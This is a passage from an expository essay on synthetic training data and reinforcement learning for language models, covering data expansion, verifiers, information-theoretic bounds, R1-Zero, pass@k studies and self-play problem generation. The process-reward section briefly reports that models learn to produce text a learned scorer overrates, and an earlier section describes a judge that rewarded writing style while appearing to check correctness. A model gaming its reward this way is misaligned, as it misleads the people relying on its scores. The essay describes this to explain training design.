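A company may want a model to learn a few hundred internal documents. Training on them directly works poorly, because each fact appears only once or twice and a model usually needs to see a fact in many forms. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Zitong Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then asks a model to explain, based on the document, how each pair or group of three is related. A document with 20 of these has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a small collection can grow into a very large one.

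Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo expand 265 articles and stories from about 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, tested without access to the texts, initially answered 39 per cent of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. Further training on the original texts did not improve its score, but training on the expanded collection raised it to 56 per cent.

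GPT-4 itself scored only about 51 per cent without the texts, so much of the smaller model's improvement must have come from the texts rather than from GPT-4's memory. The Llama model without this training scored about 60 per cent when it could look up passages as it answered. Training on the expansion therefore brought the model most of the way to that accuracy, but the expansion contained 350 times as many tokens as the texts.

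How the new texts are arranged also matters, which explains the range of gains mentioned earlier from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. Adding separate rewritten versions of each web page gave the lowest gain, while joining 32 versions of a page into one long document, or lengthening the page with explanations of its reasoning, gave the highest. A model that reads the versions together can use one to predict the next, which may help it learn what they have in common.

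### Keeping only what passes a check

Some tasks have no source document to rewrite, but a program can recognise a good answer. A model writes many solutions to a problem, a verifier marks each one, and developers train the model on those that pass. (Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check as a reward.)

As in natural selection, a filter on a model's solutions supplies more bits of information when fewer of them pass, so it matters most where the model is weakest. A poor filter also does the most harm there. Suppose a check accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of incorrect ones. On problems that the model solves half the time, about 95 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct. On problems that it solves once in 100 attempts, only about 15 per cent are, because many more of its solutions are incorrect. Proof checkers and well-designed software tests accept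 few incorrect solutions, but a language model acting as judge can accept many.

Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether solutions in mathematics, programming and logic were correct. By accident, all the correct examples came from Google's Gemini, which tends to write at length, and all the incorrect ones came from Xiaomi's MiMo, which writes more briefly. The judge learned to tell the two styles apart rather than to recognise correct solutions. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, although its written reasoning still looked like careful checking. Its accuracy improved again once the researchers balanced the sources. A developer who had used the earlier judge as a filter would have selected for long answers.

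Sometimes the verifier can also generate the data. For AlphaGeometry (2024), Google DeepMind used a program that drew random geometric diagrams, deduced everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the few facts it depended on. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, all correct by construction. A language model trained from scratch on this data, without any human proofs, worked with the same deduction program to solve 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the previous best method solved 10. The axioms and rules of geometry already implied every theorem, so the gain came from the computation that derived the theorems and made them available as training examples.

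### Open and closed pipelines

By the criterion of Li and colleagues, synthetic data can keep improving a model only if the training pipeline is open to an outside signal. When training repeats, the data processing inequality limits each round. If M_t is the model after round t, W is what one wants it to know and S is the outside signal, then

I(M_{t+1};W) ≤ I(M_t;W) + I(S;W | M_t).

In a closed pipeline the last term is zero, so the model can at best keep the information it has.

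Their example of a closed pipeline is a judge that had to infer what a user wanted and then decide whether a reply complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts and tested it on the same replies each time. It accepted fewer in every round, until it rejected nearly all of them, though each verdict looked reasonable by itself. They give no figures for this experiment, which was part of unfinished work.

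The signal can come from a proof checker, a written set of rules, a stronger teacher or a fixed judge. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic system for long tasks in which one agent proposes solutions and a separate, fixed agent evaluates them. It did much better than a single agent that judged its own work. This is weaker support than they suggest, because the evaluator is both fixed and a separate agent looking at the work afresh, and either difference could explain the improvement.

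If a fixed judge is a frozen copy of the original model, it can help restore information that later versions have lost, but it contains no information about the world that the original lacked. A teacher trained on other data can supply new facts, and so can an experiment.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, and argue that a model can avoid this by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence in them, with no outside check. This method doesn't violate the limit for closed pipelines, although it seems to contradict the criterion, because it only prevents losses and the limit allows a model to keep all its information. Filtering by confidence can't give a model facts it never encountered, although it can stop the model from learning its own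 random mistakes.

The criterion explains gains in derived structure less well. Training on checked proofs works even though a proof checker may add no outside information, and the rewritten biographies added no outside facts either. Li and colleagues call their framework primarily qualitative, and it does not predict how much a given pipeline will gain.

### A better estimate without new information

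Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, traced the source of a measurable gain from a closed pipeline. Their argument uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. For the mean of n independent measurements with variance σ², it is n/σ². An unbiased estimate is one that is right on average, and by a standard theorem its variance can't be lower than 1 divided by the Fisher information. If 100 heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, no unbiased estimate of the mean can have a typical error below one centimetre.

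Suppose a program fits a model to those 100 heights and generates a million more. The new heights depend on the population only through the original 100, so by the data processing inequality they contain no more Fisher information about the population than the original 100 do. Huang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate from the real and synthetic data together has the same minimum error as one from the real data alone, however many synthetic samples it uses. They compare adding synthetic data to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no detail.

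Accepting some bias can still improve an estimate. Suppose someone assumes in advance that the average height is 170 centimetres, and takes the midpoint between that and the measured mean. This halves the random error, from 1 centimetre to 0.5, but adds half the error of the assumption. If the true average is 171, the typical error falls to about 0.7 centimetres. If the true average is 180, it rises to about 5. A neural network also has built-in assumptions, such as that similar inputs should give similar outputs. When these assumptions suit the data, the network smooths out noise, and samples from it can give a better estimate than the raw data.

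Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulation of a molecule in a liquid, to study how the energy gap between two of the molecule's states fluctuates. This normally requires a long simulation and a lot of computation. They trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulation. Statistics computed from its output were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation, depending on the model's random starting parameters. Beyond about 4 nanoseconds of generated data, the error stopped falling, whereas more real simulation kept reducing it.

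The same reasoning applies to the language model described earlier that learned from an ensemble's text. Averaging the ensemble's predictions cancelled some of its members' individual errors, and the new model learned from the result.

Like Shannon's measure, Fisher information ignores how much computation it takes to use the data, so the bound does not rule out gains from synthetic text that makes facts and their consequences easier to learn. For the mean of 100 heights, there is almost nothing left to work out, so only bias can improve the estimate. A mathematics textbook, however, implies many results that nobody has written down.

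## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, from 2024

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI kept most of the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025. Researchers have since argued about how much a model can learn from being told only whether its answer is right or wrong, and about whether such training adds abilities or brings out those the base model already had.

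### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, started from a base model and trained only by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each problem it wrote 16 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens, and later up to 65,536. A program rewarded attempts if their mathematical answer matched the known one or their code passed a set of tests. It also rewarded attempts that kept the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections.

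The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each attempt's reward r into an "advantage":

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens in proportion to its advantage. Other terms in the formula limit how far the model moves in one step and how far it drifts from a recent copy of itself. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the answers.

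R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when graded on its most common answer across several attempts. Its attempts grew much longer, and it checked earlier steps and changed its approach more often, though nobody had shown it examples of either during this training.

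R1-Zero had probably seen examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning began. Guo and colleagues write that the base model's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which exposed it to many written-out chains of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained the main model, R1, on thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning and trained it further afterwards. R1-Zero is therefore the better test of what rewards alone can do.

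### What a verdict is worth

If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, telling it the answer supplies −log₂ p bits. If the model offers an answer that it thinks has a probability p of being right, and learns only whether it is, the verdict supplies at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average, which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| p | Bits from the answer, if it is the one with probability p | Average bits from "right" or "wrong" | Average bits from the answer, over all 1,000 possibilities |
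|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 9.96 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 9.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 1.47 |

When a model has a 0.9 probability of being right, a verdict on its answer supplies an average of 0.47 bits of information across right and wrong answers. Being given the correct answer supplies only 0.15 bits if the model is right, but many more in the 10 per cent of cases where it is wrong. The gap between 0.47 and 0.15 therefore doesn't show that a verdict supplies more information than the answer.

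The last column shows an average calculated in the same way for a competition like the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The calculation treats the model's probabilities as accurate and the other 999 answers as equally likely. The answer now supplies more information than the verdict in every row. Anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess was right, so by the data processing inequality the verdict can't supply more information than the answer. The two supply the same amount only when there are just two possible answers.

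The difference is largest for a model that is nearly always wrong. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, calculated that a model guessing at random among 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the right one, whereas a line of text shows it the right token immediately. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post about 60 small training runs in which models had to memorise a random number, reports results that agree with the theory.

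Patel concludes that reinforcement learning works well only once pretraining has raised the pass rate well above 1 per cent. He assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computing, and so argues that models spend most of their training below that level. Readers objected that power laws describe errors better than successes. If each tenfold cut in the error rate takes the same amount of computing, raising the pass rate from 90 to 99 per cent takes as much as raising it from zero to 90, and a model spends much more of its training at high pass rates. Under either assumption, a model that always fails gets no information from its attempts, so developers look for problems of medium difficulty or have models invent them.

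### A million tokens for one bit

The model also gets only one verdict per attempt, however long the attempt is. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning supply per token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable, so he estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard problem often takes more than 10,000 tokens and yields at most one bit. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. The model therefore gets less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, which is between 30,000 and 3 million times less than it gets from text.

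Ord cautions that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less from either source. He adds that a score for partial success could supply more than one bit, and that some bits matter more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever does.

His figure for text probably overstates how much a model learns. He checks it against GPT-4, which he assumes has about a trillion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens, and calculates that the model could store 3 bits per token. But this assumes 30 bits per parameter. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that networks store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, which would reduce the capacity to only 0.2 bits per token. The corrected Chinchilla law gives a similar figure, since only about 0.23 of the Chinchilla model's 2.85 bits of loss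 per token were learnable. On these figures, text still supplies around 200,000 times as much information per token as a million-token attempt.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning succeeds anyway by teaching narrow skills in great depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, from fashion to the Ming dynasty, so a better score on one test used to suggest progress on many others. He expects a better score to become a weaker sign of broad progress as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

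John Schulman reached a similar count in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), with a proof of where the limit comes from. GRPO and related methods, known as policy gradient methods, compute each update by multiplying a direction by the advantage. The direction depends only on the model and on what it wrote, so the advantage is the only part that can carry news from the checker. If G is the update, R is the unknown rule that determines the scores and Adv is the advantage, the data processing inequality gives

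I(G;R | history) ≤ H(Adv).

With two possible scores, the right-hand side is at most about one bit per attempt. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.67 megabytes, to a model with 671 billion parameters. AlphaGo Zero's first training run got about as much information from the results of its games.

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to store them. Schulman tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a compact correction to them. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the smallest standard correction has three million. Training only this correction worked as well as training the whole model when both used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. The result fits the theory but doesn't test it strictly,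 because three million parameters could hold many times more than 320,000 bits.

Thinking Machines also notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. A system that learned to predict what it would observe, such as the output of a program it was about to run, could learn much more from each attempt.

### Few bits, but about the right thing

These counts make it hard to see why reinforcement learning works so fast. The AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out in July 2026 that models often improve a great deal within ten steps. At R1-Zero's batch size, ten steps supply at most 640 bytes of verdicts. Millidge's explanation is that all of this information is about whether the solutions are correct. Most of the information in a written solution concerns choices that don't affect correctness, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore", and a model that learns to predict the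 text has to learn these choices along with the method.

Millidge supports this with the example of training a model to predict its own successful attempts as if they were ordinary text. He argues that, counting bits per token, this should far outperform reinforcement learning because every token is a target, but in practice it usually does worse.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself, and the only new information they carry about the task is that the attempt passed. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) calculates that a success that happens once in 1,000 attempts carries about ten bits, but the average over all the attempts is again at most about one bit per attempt. So both methods learn from the same pass-or-fail results, and reinforcement learning also uses the failures.

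Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They shrank the LoRA correction to 13 adjustable numbers, stored in 26 bytes, and trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

| Training | 13 numbers | 120 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| Predicting worked solutions | 83% | 84% |
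| Reinforcement learning | 91% | 95% |

They found that learning from worked solutions needed a correction 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Their explanation, which is close to Millidge's, is that a worked solution doesn't mark which features matter, so the model has to store all of them, and a tiny correction can't hold that much.

The size of the gain is less certain. In another set of results in the paper, the same model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained numbers, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. A different prompt or answer format could explain the higher starting score. If so, part of the 15-point gain came from the model learning how to present its answers. But gains on harder tests were substantial. Across six tests, including GSM8K, training 196 numbers produced 87 per cent of the improvement that came from training all 7.6 billion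 parameters.

A method for solving word problems would not fit in 26 bytes, so the correction must mostly switch on an ability the model already had, much as a few bits of selection could restore the eyes of Worden's moles. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen models saw similar problems during pretraining, since Llama models needed larger corrections for the same task. Their result supports Millidge's claim that a few bits can be enough, but only for abilities the model already nearly has.

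Millidge concedes that reinforcement learning can't teach tasks that are many bits away from what the base model can do, such as learning a language from scratch. Developers therefore add "mid-training", in which the model first learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that some of its attempts succeed. Millidge and Ord disagree about how impressive the few bits from reinforcement learning are, but both expect large gains on the trained tasks and little improvement elsewhere.

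### Solving a problem once in 256 attempts

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers need to know what the base model could already do. A single attempt is a poor guide, because a model may solve a problem only occasionally. They therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with a pass rate of p, the chance of this is

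1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is 92 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. Given 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in a test called Minerva than its trained version did. The same happened with programming and with problems that included images, though some of the starting models there had already had other training. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in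 a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent pass rate on each of 100 problems, and training raises that rate to 90 per cent on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 then rises from 5 to 54 per cent, while pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 60 per cent.

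One objection is that large k rewards guessing. AIME answers have only 1,000 possible values, so a program that guessed blindly 1,024 times would "solve" 64 per cent of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution to five out of six AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

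They go further and conclude that the base model already contains the reasoning that the trained model uses. Their direct evidence is that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but they tested only two problems. The claim is also hard to refute as stated, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so even an untrained network would eventually write a correct proof. A more useful test is whether the base model can find a solution in a practical number of attempts, and it did for most of the problems in this study.

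Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote. A distilled model scored well above its base model at every k. This fits the count of bits, because a written solution supplies information at every token, and these solutions came from a model that had learned things the base model had not.

The study shows that several common training runs made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. It can't show that reinforcement learning never adds abilities. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from eight to 32 slightly improved the trained model's results, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models stayed clearly ahead of their base versions. This doesn't refute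 Yue's study, because the comparison stops at 16 attempts and the base models there often needed more than that to catch up.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A falling pass@256 can hide real gains because it reflects only the total number of problems solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems. During ordinary training, a noticeable share of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved.

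Some of those gains could be luck. If the base model has a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. The paper's other experiment is less vulnerable to chance. When the researchers restricted updates to the problems hardest for the model, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. This suggests that the narrowing comes partly from continued training on problems the model can already solve, and that developers could avoid it.

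Longer training may help too. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran a project called ProRL, in which they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it was given. But the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the rewards may have strengthened skills it had partly learned through distillation rather than taught it new ones. Without a full record of its training data, nobody could rule out that it had seen similar problems.

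*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such gains could arise because reinforcement learning improves small steps that the model can already do, which then combine into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 44,000 attempts, and pass@1,024 will almost always be zero. At 95 per cent per step, it solves the problem about once in five attempts. One can describe this as a new ability, because the model now solves a problem that was out of practical reach, or as greater reliability at 30 steps it could already do.

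Other researchers have tried to isolate the skill of combining operations. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues gave a pretrained model simple operations, f and g, and used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one to the result of the other, f(g(x)). They reported that the model acquired a skill of combining that it had not shown before. But the model had already seen many other examples of such combinations in its pretraining text, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened that habit. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) accepts the evidence that models can learn to compose skills they have from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. It also cites a theoretical result that in many cases reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing good answers.

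### A model with a known past

The best way to establish what a base model learned is to control all its training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". Pretraining consisted of random chains of single steps that either shortened or lengthened a string. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target letter, and was rewarded only if it ended on that letter.

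The model could write at most 256 tokens, which was enough to solve the easiest problems one rule at a time. Harder problems needed one to four more steps than would fit, so the model could solve them only with shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above. Pretraining contained no such combined steps.

The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, it could solve problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts. The experimenters knew every rule, so they could check each step. Early in training, nearly all the steps in successful attempts were single rules. Valid combinations of rules became common later, and by the end the model was mostly reusing combinations it had found earlier.

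Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model to predict its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then stopped improving after filling its writing with invalid shortcuts. The reward depended on the last letter and the format, not on whether each step followed the rules, so an attempt could contain a bad step and still end correctly by luck. The model then learned to copy the bad step too.

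GRPO is less vulnerable because it compares successes with failures. If n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, its effect on that kind of step is proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the four successes and six of the 12 failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so training makes the shortcut less likely. Training on successes alone would make it more likely. Comparing a group of attempts at the same problem gives some evidence about which step contributed to failure, whereas the death of a single gazelle gives no evidence about its cause.

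The experimenters then changed the pretraining data. When the model had rarely seen one shortening step follow another, reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts. A control model had seen shortening steps as often as a model that later succeeded, but more of them in isolation. It did about as badly as a model that had seen fewer shortening steps. So the base model needed practice at carrying a reduction through several steps, though it did not need to know the shortcuts.

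This design can show that reinforcement learning created procedures absent from the training data, which no study of an ordinary language model can do. It doesn't show how often this happens in models trained on internet text. The token limit also makes the new ability a special case. The combined steps let the model reach an answer in fewer tokens, but without the limit, a sequence of rules it had already learned would have led to the same answer, so the shortcuts are derived structure.

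Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to simplify logical circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names so that the model could not recall simplifications from its earlier training, and first taught it to remove one operation at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved problems that exceeded the token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved within 16 attempts 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required. The fall from 27 to 4 suggests that the new procedures extended the model's reach by only a few steps.

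### More information from each attempt

If one bit per attempt is the bottleneck, a developer can try to get more information from each attempt. AlphaGo Zero did this by learning from its search at every move. Language models have no equally reliable search, but a developer can score each step of a solution as well as the final answer.

In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Peiyi Wang and colleagues scored each step of a solution without human markers. A model continues a partial solution several times, and the latest step's score depends on whether the continuations reach the known answer. A second model learns to predict these scores and supplies them during reinforcement learning. A Mistral model with seven billion parameters solved 81.8 per cent of problems in GSM8K and 31.3 per cent in MATH, a harder collection, when trained with learned scores for the final answer alone. Scores for each step raised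 these results to 84.1 and 33.0 per cent. These modest gains came from more computation on the same known answers, not from additional facts.

Learned scores can also be exploited. In large training runs, models learn to produce text that the scorer overrates, so DeepSeek did not use learned scores for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, either for individual steps or for whole solutions. A fixed rule that compares two numbers provides less information but is harder to exploit.

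Scores for individual tokens can supply far more, because, as *sft v rl* points out, the ceiling then grows in proportion to the length of the attempt. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt and a stronger teacher gives its own probabilities for every token, so the student learns where it went wrong. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm with its own AI researchers, uses this method to compress what a large model learned from rewards into a correction of a few kilobytes, because training so few parameters directly on rewards often gives poor results.

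Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models (2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. The model had already learned from a teacher's solutions and scored 55.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours. Distillation also raised pass@64 from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, although the difference is only one problem out of 30. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, and a developer whose model is already the strongest available has no better teacher to use.

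A model can get written feedback without a teacher. When a program fails a test, the result is one bit, but the error message may include the faulty line and the value that caused the failure. A message of 30 tokens at about 3 bits each carries around 90 bits. Policy gradient methods reduce all of this to a score. GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Instead, a language model reads the record of several attempts, including any error messages, and rewrites the instructions for the next ones. In the first results, on four tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 10 per cent on average with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. What it learns has to fit into about a page of instructions, and it needs a model that has already learned from text how to interpret error messages.

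## Models that set their own problems, from 2025

R1-Zero learned from rewards alone, but people still had to collect its problems and their answers or tests. In 2025 several groups tried to remove this human contribution by having models write their own problems. This work took place during a public dispute about whether AI should learn from people at all.

### Experience or imitation

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data limits what AI can achieve. Existing text can't contain discoveries that nobody has made, and a system that learns from people's ratings can't find strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They want agents that act over long periods and learn from rewards that arise in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results.

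Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the expert answers of 300 years ago, which would reason about physics in Newton's terms. People got beyond Newton by forming hypotheses and testing them, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that can't do this will become an "echo chamber" of human knowledge. The data processing inequality supports their argument for information that has to come from outside, such as the measurements that led to quantum mechanics, but not for structure that can be derived from what the agent already has. Their own example, AlphaProof, is a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It went well beyond its human data without observing anything in the physical world.

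Their claim would look weaker if models trained only on human text and human ratings kept making important discoveries, or if agents that learn from experience stopped improving whenever the supply of human data ended.

Sutton took the argument further on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September. Karpathy's reply, which MarketNews reposted, describes Sutton's ideal as Alan Turing's "child machine", which learns by interacting with the world, without pretraining on web pages. Karpathy objects that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because it inherits most of that ability through evolution. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which he calls "our crappy evolution". Willison quotes Karpathy's view that imitating human text produces "ghosts" instead of animals, though developers could make them more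 animal-like over time.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, reports Patel's answer that evolution had to fit everything into three gigabytes of DNA, so it must have found a way of learning rather than a body of knowledge. (The genome's capacity is only 775 megabytes, which strengthens Patel's point.) Karpathy largely accepts this, because his argument is practical. An agent that learned language or science at a reasonable cost without human text would weaken that argument, as would evidence that habits learned from text hinder later training. So far, agents without human data have succeeded mainly in games and other simulations.

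Systems that write their own problems test a position between dependence on human data and independence from it. They start with a model that has already learned from human text, then train it further without human-written problems.

### How Absolute Zero works

The best-known example is the system in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where one model both proposes and solves tasks in the programming language Python. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it. For example, the program might return the second-largest number in a list, and the input might be the list 4, 9, 7. An interpreter, the software that runs Python code, executes the program twice. It rejects the task if the program fails, uses certain risky software packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise it records the output, here 7.

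The solver then has to work out a missing part. In one kind of task, it is given the program and the input and has to predict the output. In another, it is given the program and the output and has to find an input that works. The list 7, 8 would also be correct here, and the interpreter can confirm this by running the program on that list. In a third kind, the solver is given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it has not been shown.

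The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the solver attempts each task eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for a task solved once, 0.5 for a task solved four times, and zero for a task solved every time or never. Zhao and colleagues say this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves, even though verdicts are most informative near a pass rate of one half.

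Reinforcement learning then updates the model in both roles. Valid tasks are stored, and the proposer's prompt for each new task includes a few of them with an instruction to write something different. The only task people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models. A version with seven billion parameters and extra training on code raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although it had practised only on programs. The best earlier model of this size in their comparison, which had learned from 57,000 human-supplied problems, averaged 48.6 per cent.

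Two other results make the gain look more ordinary. The standard Qwen model of the same size reached 46.8 per cent with this method, almost the same as the 46.7 per cent of Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human mathematics problems. The gains grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps on tasks like those in training. This fits the view that such training mostly develops abilities the model already has from pretraining.

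"Zero data" therefore refers only to the problems. The starting models had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code, and people designed the types of task. The interpreter computes reliably, like a proof checker, so the loop can work out consequences of what it already contains but can't add outside information.

### Majority votes and documents

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in August 2025, removes the interpreter as well. One model, the challenger, writes questions. Another, the solver, answers each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct for training. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the most common one.

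A majority vote can correct scattered mistakes but strengthens shared ones. Suppose the solver answers a question 16 times. If ten answers are right and the other six all differ, training makes the right answer more common. If seven are right and the other nine give the same wrong answer, training makes that wrong answer more common. The second case becomes more likely as the questions get harder. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the majority's accuracy in R-Zero fell from 79 to 63 per cent, and that the model got worse after three or four rounds.

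SPICE, their own system, gives the challenger a document that the solver can't see. The challenger writes a question whose answer is in the document. Early in training, the challenger used a passage on eclipses to ask for the diameter of the Moon. Later it invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star, and asked how far away the star was. The solver had to use the ratio of sizes to get an answer that matched a distance stated in the passage. The documents make the pipeline open to outside information, although the starting model may already have read some of them.

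Liu and colleagues ran all three methods on the same starting models. The table shows average scores, in per cent, across 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
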